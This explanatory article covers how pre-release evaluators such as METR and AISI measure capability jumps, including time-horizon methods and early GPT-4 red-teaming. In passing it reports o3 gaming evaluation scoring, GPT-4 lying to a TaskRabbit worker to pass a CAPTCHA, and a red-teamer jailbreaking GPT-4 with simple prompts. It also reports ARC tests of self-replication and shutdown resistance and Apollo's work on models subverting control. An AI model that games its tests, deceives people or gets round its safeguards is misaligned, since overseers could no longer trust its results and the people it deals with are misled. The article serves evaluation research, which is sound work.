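# How pre-release evaluators update their capability estimates after a generational jump

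## Who tests models before release, and what counts as a jump

A pre-release evaluator is a person or organisation that tests an AI model before the public can use it. Some evaluators work for the company that built the model, and others work for a government, a nonprofit or a security firm. They mostly look for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks unaided or guiding someone through dangerous biology. They produce a capability estimate, which states what they think the model can do when testers draw out its best performance, and how uncertain they are.

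A new model is usually somewhat better than the last one, and evaluators adjust their old estimate only modestly. Occasionally a model can do things its predecessor could not do at all. Evaluators then have to estimate its capabilities with tests they built for weaker models, often within days. The main cases so far are OpenAI's GPT-4, which outsiders first tried in 2022; Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the spring of 2026; and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, from that autumn.

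### The evaluators and what they get

A developer's own staff, who have access to a model throughout training, are the first to test it. They work under the company's safety framework, published rules that set out the protections required at each level of dangerous capability. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework and describes outside testing as a supplement to the evaluations done under it. The company has supported outside testing since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of long autonomous work, deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking, and let the outside teams use their own methods.

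The same few outside evaluators recur. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside a British government department, and its hacking tests feature heavily in the 2026 cases. METR, a nonprofit, is best known for measuring a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert working time, that the model completes at a given success rate. Apollo Research looks for deception, sabotage and scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals the developer did not intend. Its *Scheming research* page lists an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol alongside pre-release versions. For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular had the model attack real software and hardware as well as artificial exercises.

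Outside evaluators usually receive a checkpoint, a version of the model saved at one point in its training, which may differ from the version the public later gets. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that assessors of its o3 model had both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. Results can vary between checkpoints. The news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* says that an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later checkpoint in 6 of 10. That gap alone is weak evidence that the later checkpoint was more capable, because two equally good checkpoints, each succeeding a little under half the time, would differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such comparisons. But the later checkpoint also solved an industrial-control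 exercise that no earlier model had solved.

The result also depends on elicitation, which covers the prompts, tools and computing budget that testers use to get a model's best performance. A model that fails a task may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor tools. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR complained about the short testing time for o3 in 2025 and expected more elicitation effort to raise the scores. METR also saw o3 game the scoring, which makes a model look more capable than it is. A hurried estimate may therefore be too high or too low, although people often treat it as a lower bound.

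### How long the testing lasts

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* outlines how staff spend their time on an evaluation. They first set up access to the new model and learn how it behaves, which for an unreleased model includes working with security controls and unfamiliar software interfaces. They then do elicitation on a small development set of tasks, choosing the software that gives the model its tools and fixing spurious failures. Finally, they run every task in a separate, larger test set six times independently, for about a thousand runs in total.

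In theory those runs take a day, but in practice the infrastructure breaks or a task turns out to be faulty, and METR has to restart. Afterwards staff check whether the model had a large enough computing budget, and several people review the runs that automatic and manual searches flagged as possible cheating. METR estimates that the whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

Evaluators don't always get that long. METR had limited time in March 2026 to test an early version of Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, and METR added its measurement to the public record on 8 May. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that AISI had a pre-release GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026. AISI had spent five months building the cyber range (a simulated computer network for testing whole attacks) it used to test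 the model. A typical successful run took over fifteen hours. Testers can run many attempts side by side, so four days is enough for a dozen, but it leaves little time to start again if someone discovers on the third day that the set-up was wrong.

AISI published on 1 December, around two weeks after OpenAI launched the model. This lag is common. METR's is partly due to its policy of publishing a time horizon once the model is public and METR is confident in the estimate. METR also skips some models for lack of staff. When it added Mythos Preview in May, it had no estimate for GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing about a model from the absence of a published estimate.

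### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators began to get longer and deeper access during 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers). The exercise covered one month and examined the risk from AI agents working inside the companies.

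By autumn 2026, "embedded" evaluation had become a popular term. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) distinguishes embedded evaluators from external ones, who test a model from outside the company. Embedded evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, observe models during training and talk to the staff who make the decisions. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet settled what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report or who should pay them.

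In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Anthropic said it wants to be accountable for its decisions but cannot publish all the evidence behind them, because some is commercially sensitive and some would help malicious actors. Evaluators can look at that evidence and publish their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six members, with company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto what METR publishes (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

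Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's first large piece of work under this sort of access. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from 12 August, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and headcount, which is far more than a test of a few days allows. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can see METR's conclusions but only some of the evidence behind them.

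METR has the right to disclose that material was redacted and whether its findings relied on the redacted material. It used that right in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In the same review, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but added that those models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

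OpenAI's programme followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (which studies the behaviour of AI agents) and Goodfire (which analyses models' internal workings). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception and similar behaviour. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people spending four months investigating whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them under control. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success.

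*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information from what it publishes, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so.

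Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access in September. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the terms fell short of that. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also called the pilot much more restrictive than promised. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the work, perhaps so far that Apollo could not answer its main questions.

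These first OpenAI assessments cover alignment and safeguards. They do not replace the short outside tests of what a new model can do, and outside evaluators will probably still base their capability estimates for the next OpenAI model on days or weeks of testing.

The evaluators' independence is also disputed. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve evaluation groups, is too entangled with the industry through its funders and staff who move between companies, charities and evaluators. In his follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, he finds loopholes in the forum's conflict-of-interest standard. The hardest to close is future access. An evaluator who fears not being invited to test the next model has a reason to go easy on the current one, and disclosing past payments doesn't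 remove that reason.

METR's remark about the early-warning threshold and Apollo's public complaint are some evidence against the worry that evaluators soften their reports, since both were unwelcome to the developers. They can't settle the question, because a report that an evaluator had quietly softened would look like any other mild report. The UK government funds AISI, which removes the funding problem, but AISI still needs developers to share their unreleased models.

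### Why testers switch the safeguards off

AISI tested the two Astra models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so that it could measure what the models can do separately from what the safeguards prevent. AISI warns in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the results therefore do not reflect performance in public deployment.

OpenAI's own figures show how badly safeguards can distort a measurement of capability. On a set of jailbreak tests (attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden hacking help), Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. An evaluator who measured hacking skill with those safeguards on could easily conclude that Astra, the newer model, was the weaker hacker, although Irregular and AISI both found it much stronger. Someone may also find a new jailbreak or steal the model, and whoever has to plan for that needs to know what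 the model can do without its safeguards.

Control measures are anything that limits the harm a capable model can do. They include safeguards against misuse, security against theft, restrictions on who may use the model, and repairs to software that it could attack. Some apply before any customer is involved. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes monitoring the model's full activity, including its chains of thought, and an alignment evaluation that the model had to pass before staff could use it internally. Evaluators also test control measures, but as a separate exercise with separate scores.

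### Two meanings of "jump"

"Jump" can mean a large gain over the previous model. A generational jump is a gain of this kind, large enough to include tasks that the previous model could not do at all. "Jump" can also mean a departure from the trend, where a model performs well above the level that past progress would have predicted for its date.

A hypothetical example shows the difference. Suppose the time horizon of the best models has been doubling every four months. A developer's last model, then the best available, had a time horizon of two hours, and its successor, released a year later, has a time horizon of sixteen hours. The successor is a generational jump, because its time horizon is eight times as long and it completes plenty of work that the old model never finished. But it is also exactly on the trend, because a year contains three doublings, and three doublings of two hours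 make sixteen.

Now suppose the same successor had come out after only four months. The trend would have predicted four hours, so sixteen hours would put the model two doublings, or eight months, ahead of the trend. A side-by-side test of the two models would give the same result in both cases. To detect a departure from the trend, an evaluator also needs release dates and a common scale that covers earlier models.

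Whether a model counts as a jump also depends on which predecessor it is compared with. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated company attack, so no OpenAI model that AISI had tested by then had completed it. GPT-5.5 later did so in 3 of 10 attempts. On that exercise, GPT-5.5 was a jump for OpenAI but matched the early Mythos checkpoint.

The two meanings of "jump" also call for different responses. If a model has new dangerous abilities, its developer needs protections to match, even if forecasters expected the model. A departure from the trend is a reason to reconsider how fast the whole field is moving. Mythos Preview looks like such a departure. The blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* calculated that, on a composite of many benchmarks, the model gained in two months about what had previously taken six, or more than eight by another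 method. The calculation used scores read off a chart by eye.

The Astra result is harder to classify. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved the range in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. That is about as clear a generational jump as a test can show, and AISI also calls it evidence of a rapid advance since April. But this was a single new test, with no history of scores from which to draw a trend.

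## What the early testers of GPT-4 concluded from hands-on use

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In between, outsiders tested the model mostly by thinking up tasks, reading its answers and forming an opinion. The *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document OpenAI published with the release, reports that the testers included more than 50 experts in fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity, law and healthcare.

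Nathan Labenz, whose company Waymark makes video advertisements with AI, left an unusually detailed account. He got access as a customer and then joined the red team, the group OpenAI had asked to look for harmful behaviour. He spent 80 hours a week on this work for two months, according to his November 2023 essay, *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*.

### Tasks the old model failed

Labenz had used OpenAI's text-davinci-002, the best public model at the time, heavily and knew where it fell short. In The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*, a podcast episode from two weeks after the launch, he describes working through those failures with GPT-4 on the first night. GPT-4 wrote a Waymark script from instructions alone, which no earlier model had come close to doing. Earlier models also couldn't count words, and might produce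 three or seven when asked for five. GPT-4 wrote a series of opening sentences for children's stories, each exactly seven words long.

Old failures are a sensible place to start, because a task that both models pass doesn't show how they differ. But Labenz had only the failures he had run into while making video advertisements. To see how far the improvement extended, he re-enacted real conversations he had had with a doctor, a dentist and an immigration lawyer. He knew that the model invented facts and that he wouldn't notice in a field he didn't know. Using real conversations meant he could compare its advice with what the professionals had told him.

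In the dentist case, Labenz described an odd lump of white material that a previous dentist had left on the back of a tooth. The model listed possible materials, including one that dentists harden with ultraviolet light, and Labenz then remembered that happening. It recommended roughly the same removal procedure he had eventually undergone. He says he didn't cherry-pick these cases or tinker much with the prompts, and that the hard part was finding cases he could grade.

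Such an unusual case is unlikely to have appeared in the training data, which strengthens this evidence. But Labenz already knew the outcome when he played the patient, so he may have given hints unintentionally.

One early tester concluded that GPT-4 matched experts on many routine tasks but made no new discoveries. During his two months of testing, at least two papers each reported a task that AI still couldn't do. He tried a few of their test questions on GPT-4, and it answered them correctly.

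Others were much less impressed by the same model. One red-team member reported no improvement over GPT-3. Labenz said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he was sure the tester was using it wrongly, and in his essay he blames prompts that kept the model from reasoning step by step. OpenAI's staff weren't sure the model would be useful for knowledge work. Labenz suspected this was because they were experts who naturally noticed its failures at the frontier of their own fields.

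A generational jump is also easy to miss when someone tries only a handful of everyday prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a blind comparison on 5,214 user prompts, in which human raters preferred GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% and did not prefer it on the other 30% or so.

In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, gave an early, text-only version of GPT-4 strange tasks so that it could not simply repeat memorised answers. They asked it to prove in rhyming verse that there are infinitely many primes, and to draw a unicorn in a graphics programming language. They concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early, incomplete version of artificial general intelligence, but acknowledged that their approach was subjective and informal.

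The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that outsiders couldn't test the claim properly because OpenAI had not disclosed the training data. The strangeness of the tasks weakens this objection, since the training data probably didn't include a rhyming proof quite like the one the model wrote. But a collection of striking successes doesn't show how often the model fails. Labenz told 80,000 Hours that people sometimes mocked these papers, but he thought reading them was the next best thing to using the model.

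### Looking for the new limit

GPT-4's most obvious limit was its memory. The version Labenz tested could hold about 45 minutes of conversation. He wondered whether the model could get around this limit by dividing a job among copies of itself. With its help, he wrote a program that gave GPT-4 a goal and let it run code and call a fresh copy of itself to handle part of the work.

The model understood the setup immediately but made mistakes in the details. Labenz asked it whether Queen Elizabeth II was still alive. She had just died, after the model's training data ended. The model made a sound plan, searched the web and fetched the right pages, but then wrote code to check whether a headline contained one exact phrase. When the code didn't find the phrase, the model concluded that she was alive. Labenz added a step in which the model checked the final answer, but it approved the mistake.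 He told The Cognitive Revolution that he never really got past this problem.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, tested a similar set-up more systematically. ARC connected GPT-4 to a program that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate to copies of itself. It then examined whether this system, running on a rented server with a little money, could earn more, copy itself and make itself harder to shut down. OpenAI reported that the versions ARC tested were ineffective at this.

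For *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), Kinniment, Sato and colleagues built four agents, three on GPT-4 (one of them a pre-release version) and one on Anthropic's Claude. Each attempted 12 tasks, from finding a password in a set of files to carrying out a phishing attack on a student who had consented. The team chose tasks that an AI should mostly be able to do if it could survive and spread by itself. The agents completed only the easiest ones, so the team judged them far from having that ability.

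The failures looked a lot like the ones Labenz had seen. The agents often proposed plausible plans and carried out many of the steps, but they couldn't recover when something went wrong. In one phishing run of more than a hundred actions, the agent researched a different person with the same name as its target.

Two separate efforts found that small errors ruined good plans, which is more useful to know than either finding alone. It also suggests that the limit wasn't very secure, since better software or a slightly more careful model might remove many such errors. Kinniment and colleagues said that their tests gave no good assurance about the next generation, such as a model with 100 times the effective computing power, unless someone also tested it partway through training. Beth Barnes of ARC had similarly written in March 2023 that the systems of the time weren't capable enough to pose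 very large risks, but that this could change quickly.

### Why Labenz thought control was falling behind

Labenz first used a version that OpenAI had trained only to be helpful, and it complied with whatever he asked, including requests for help with violence. Later the red team received a "safety" version that OpenAI expected to refuse every unsafe category. It refused the bluntest request, but Labenz got around its refusals within minutes by very simple means. When he reported this, OpenAI's staff said they couldn't reproduce it.

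Labenz reasoned that OpenAI was releasing a new generation about every 18 months, that this one was far more capable than the last, and that its safeguards barely worked. He told 80,000 Hours he thought GPT-4 would be safe enough to release because, even without safeguards, it could not help anyone cause a catastrophe. He was much less sure about its successor. He asked what conditions the safeguards had to meet before launch, and staff said they couldn't discuss it.

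By his account, he then took his concerns to a member of OpenAI's board, who had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it. Soon afterwards, he says, OpenAI removed him from the red team for talking to people outside the company.

Labenz changed his view within weeks, after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 with the weaker GPT-3.5 and he ran his saved red-team prompts on it. The public found plenty of jailbreaks on the first day, but the safeguards were far better than any he had seen during the project. He wrote to OpenAI calling this a major positive update. He also inferred that the company was using a less capable model to test protections for the stronger one.

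The picture in the autumn of 2022 was so gloomy because Labenz saw most of GPT-4's capability but very little of its eventual protection. Most of a model's ability comes from pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text, and developers add most of the safeguards afterward. OpenAI found that the later training on human feedback made no significant difference to GPT-4's exam results. Capability would therefore have looked far ahead of control measures at that moment, even if the two were keeping pace from one released model to the next. A fair comparison required the finished safeguards of both generations.

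OpenAI reported that the released GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. But Labenz had written a phishing prompt that openly described the task as a crime, and it worked on every version of GPT-4 until GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, even though he reported it after each update. Turbo refused the original wording but complied with a subtler one. Both findings can be true because the 82% is an average over a set of test requests, and a criminal needs only one prompt that works.

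### Where hands-on judgement goes wrong

Testers' conclusions about GPT-4 depend heavily on which tasks they pick. In its most famous result, a simulated bar exam, GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile of human test-takers, while GPT-3.5 scored around the 10th. Other exams in the same set could support a very different conclusion.

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (out of 400) | 213 | 298 |
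| AP Calculus BC (out of 5) | 1 | 4 |
| GRE Writing (out of 6) | 4 | 4 |
| AP English Literature (out of 5) | 2 | 2 |
| AMC 10 mathematics contest (out of 150) | 36 | 30 |

After an afternoon with GPT-4 and its predecessor, a lawyer might have seen a jump in ability while an English teacher saw little change. Hacking ability also improved only modestly. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 could explain some security flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at building attacks that exploited them.

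Published examples are also a selected sample. OpenAI said it had cherry-picked those in the system card to illustrate particular risks. In the best known, GPT-4 gets a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out bots). When the worker asks whether it is a robot, GPT-4 claims to have a vision impairment. According to details METR published about the test, the prompt had told the model to hire a human and supplied a TaskRabbit account. Many readers took the example as a model scheming its way past an obstacle, but it is evidence only that GPT-4 would lie to a person to finish a task, not that it thought of hiring one.

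Testers also differed on how readily GPT-4 refused requests. One told the Financial Times (2023) that the model kept pushing back when they tried hard to get it to recommend conversion therapy. Labenz had found that the early version would do anything he asked. The two may have used different versions or different prompts, and there is no way to tell from informal testing.

Labenz thought the red team itself was weak. He counted about 30 participants, of whom half were barely engaged and most had little skill at prompting. Another member, Aviv Ovadya of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said in Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says* that such testing had to go further. OpenAI acknowledged that its testers leaned towards highly educated people with ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that their work was not a comprehensive evaluation.

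Test results can also mislead when the model has already seen the material. OpenAI found that GPT-4 had seen a minority of the exam questions in training, so it also scored each exam without those questions and reported the lower result. It discarded its results on BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, after finding that parts of it had been accidentally included in the training data. Outside testers couldn't run such checks because they didn't have the training data. Testing the model on private events, such as the dentist visit, is a decent substitute, though the model may still have read about something similar.

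ARC was further limited by having access only to early versions of GPT-4. According to OpenAI, the final version had a longer memory and in some cases solved problems better, and both improvements were relevant to what had held the earlier versions back. ARC also couldn't fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on the tasks in question. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reach a reliable judgement.

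After the launch, OpenAI introduced plug-ins that connected ChatGPT to other companies' services. Dan Hendrycks, a member of the red team, warned the Financial Times that these could leave humans out of the loop. A negative result on an early checkpoint therefore needs some allowance for later improvement, and METR (2024) recommends a safety margin for this reason.

Finally, two models are too few to establish a rate of progress. Any two points lie on a straight line, so they don't show how much the next model might deviate from it. The estimated rate also depends on which date is used for GPT-4. It finished training about 26 months after GPT-3 appeared in mid-2020, and was released about 33 months after. Progress looks roughly a quarter faster when measured to the end of training rather than to release. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) later made it possible to fit a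 trend through many models.

### What smaller models could predict

OpenAI had a more formal way to forecast GPT-4. Before spending the money on a huge training run, it trained much smaller models by the same methods and extrapolated. It first predicted the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, with the formula

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here C is the computing power used in training, c is a floor that the loss cannot fall below however large C gets, and a and b come from fitting the curve to the small models. The exponent b is negative, so the loss falls towards c as C grows. None of the small models used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. OpenAI's forecast, made shortly after the main run began, was highly accurate.

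Loss doesn't tell anyone what a model can do, so OpenAI also forecast results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Before the run finished, it predicted the pass rate from models with at most a thousandth of the computing power, using

−E[log(pass rate)] = αC⁻ᵏ

The negative logarithm of the pass rate, averaged over problems, shrinks to zero as the pass rate approaches 100%. If more computing halves this average, for instance, a model that used to solve a problem 25% of the time will solve it about 50% of the time. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest.

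OpenAI's method for predicting GPT-4's pass rates from smaller models used only problems that every model in the comparison could solve at least once, given many attempts, because very low pass rates are difficult or impossible to estimate. The method could predict that GPT-4 would be more reliable at tasks small models occasionally managed. But a generational jump also includes tasks the previous model could not do at all, and the method provided little information about those.

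Extrapolating from earlier models could also predict a decline where there was an improvement. In a test called Hindsight Neglect, the model has to judge whether a bet was wise when it was made, regardless of how it turned out. Among earlier models, bigger ones did worse, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI gave this as an example of a capability that remained hard to predict.

Labenz noticed the same gap as a user. He told The Cognitive Revolution that a lower loss means a better model, but that nobody knew how to predict from the loss curve which tasks would become possible, so someone had to try them to find out.

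### What scores miss

Hands-on testing is still useful even though evaluators now have far better measurements, largely because people read what the model did. In a score, the question about the Queen would have counted as one wrong answer. Labenz read the steps and saw that the plan was fine, that an overly strict check of a headline had ruined it, and that the model was bad at catching its own errors. An evaluator can use these details to guess how soon the failure might disappear.

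Evaluators also catch false successes by reading the model's work. When a model games the scoring, as METR saw o3 do, an automatic scorer can record a pass.

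## Putting successive models on one scale

According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, most benchmarks last only one to three years before models solve nearly everything in them. A test that was hard for GPT-4 therefore can't distinguish between two models from late 2026, and GPT-4 would have scored near zero on a test that can. To compare models several generations apart, evaluators need to know how much harder one test is than another. METR and AISI measure difficulty by how long a task takes a human expert, while Epoch infers it from the scores of many models.

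### From human times to a time horizon

To time a task, METR pays skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt it as fast as they can. They average about five years' experience and usually get the same instructions and tools as the model. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. If METR has no usable human time for a task, a researcher estimates its length, sometimes with an expert's help.

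The model then attempts every task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is the length of the task, and h and β are two numbers that METR estimates separately for each model. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. If β is 0.6, for instance, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by almost half. (METR writes the formula with natural logarithms, which changes the value of β but not the curve.)

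The best values of h and β are those that make the observed passes and fails most likely. Many tasks resemble one another, so METR groups them into families and divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 similar tasks then counts as much as four unrelated ones.

The 80% horizon follows from the same curve. σ(x) equals 0.8 when eˣ = 0.8/0.2 = 4, which means x = ln 4, or about 1.39. Setting the expression inside σ equal to that gives

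β(log₂ h − log₂ t) = ln 4

log₂ t = log₂ h − (ln 4)/β

t = h / 2^((ln 4)/β)

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a β of 0.6. Then (ln 4)/β is about 2.31, and 2 to that power is about 5, so the 80% horizon is about a fifth as long, or 3.2 hours. Another model with the same 50% horizon but a β of 1.2 would have an 80% horizon of about 7.2 hours. The two models would look equally capable from their 50% horizons alone, although the second is much more reliable on work that takes half a day.

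The gap can be even wider in practice. In March 2026, METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were about 12 hours at 50% and only about 70 minutes at 80%.

In the first invented case, the same formula gives a 99% horizon of under five minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few broken tasks could badly distort the result.

A model can also succeed every time on some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and fail every time on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours on METR's first suite. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

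### METR's software suite

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced the current task suite in January 2026. It has 228 tasks, up 34% from 170 in the first version. The suite consists of 66 very short software tasks; 157 software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks from the HCAST collection; and five machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench. The shortest tasks take a person about a second, and the longest take more than 20 hours.

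METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The tasks it removed or revised generally had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or loopholes that a model could exploit. It also raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which narrowed the uncertainty for strong models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had human completion times for only five of those 31 tasks and relied on estimates for the others.

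At the same time, METR replaced Vivaria, its own software for running evaluations, with Inspect, which AISI developed. To check whether the switch affected its estimates, METR ran five models on the old tasks in both systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes in Vivaria to 164 in Inspect, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. Two of the five models, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better in Vivaria, probably because its prompts and tools happened to suit them. METR concluded that the new software explained only a small part of the changes in its estimates, and that most came from the new tasks and from chance.

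These are the 50% horizons, in minutes, of four models on the two suites:

| Model | First suite | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |

GPT-5's horizon was about 26 times GPT-4's on the first suite and about 61 times on version 1.1, though neither model had changed and each model's new estimate was within its old confidence interval. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. An evaluator measuring a jump therefore has to run both models on the same version of the suite. This isn't always possible. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the older ones.

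### How much the estimate depends on METR's choices

Even on a single version, the confidence intervals often extend from half to double the central estimate. METR calculates them by repeatedly resampling the task families, tasks and attempts, and refitting the curve each time. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) names the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty. When METR left out the 15% or so of its tasks that are public, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from about 12 hours to about 7. A handful of tasks made a big difference to the headline figure because the model had done extremely well on the public RE-Bench problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems, so the high scores probably reflect a real strength in one kind of work.

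The shape of the curve can also lower a model's estimated horizon when its results improve. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The formula predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so occasional failures on them flatten the whole fitted curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

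METR also tried other curves. For recent models, reasonable alternatives cut the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. When METR tested the curves on task families left out of the fit, a single slope for all models predicted the results best. The slopes METR estimates for individual models therefore seem to be partly noise, and a difference between two models' 80% horizons may be too.

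The human times are imprecise too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest estimates are probably shorter than estimated, since some rank that high only because of error. This inflates the 50% horizons of the newest models, because older models rarely solve those tasks. When METR tried to correct for this, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 25–40%, while the horizons of models before Opus 4.5 hardly changed. The correction is very uncertain, but it suggests that errors in task length make a generational jump look bigger than it is.

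### AISI's cyber suite

AISI applies the same idea to hacking in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Its "narrow" suite consists of self-contained exercises in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system. They test skills such as reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code) and attacking websites. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and AISI has few human times for those six. It has too few cyber ranges to calculate a horizon from them, so it reports those results separately.

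Unlike METR, AISI focuses on the 80% horizon and limits every model to 2.5 million tokens per task. (A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one.) Under these conditions, AISI estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon at 16 minutes.

METR's first suite had given the same model a 50% horizon of 122 minutes, but the difference in success threshold alone could explain much of the gap. With a β of 0.6, a 50% horizon of 122 minutes corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 25 minutes. The tasks and token limits also differ, so the two figures don't contradict each other.

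The token limit is low compared with the up to 100 million tokens AISI allows in its cyber ranges, and AISI thinks models would probably improve with even more. AISI acknowledges that the limit and the simple software around the model lead it to underestimate what the model can do. It keeps the limit because giving every model the same resources makes results from different years comparable, and because without it the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon.

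However, AISI has found that recent models gain the most from extra tokens, so a fixed token limit probably leaves out more of a new model's ability than an old one's. This probably makes the jump between them look smaller. Someone planning defences against a well-funded attacker should assume the model can do more than its 80% horizon indicates.

### Why a horizon is not how long a model can work alone

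The hours in a 16-hour horizon are the time a human expert would need for a task, used as a measure of its difficulty. People often misread the figure as the time a model can work unattended. METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model might finish a 16-hour task in an afternoon.

A model can also keep running for days without having a long horizon. It could, for example, be working through a thousand separate maths problems that each take a person an hour. METR would count this as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split the work and finish in an hour. In a typical long task, such as debugging a complicated system, each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

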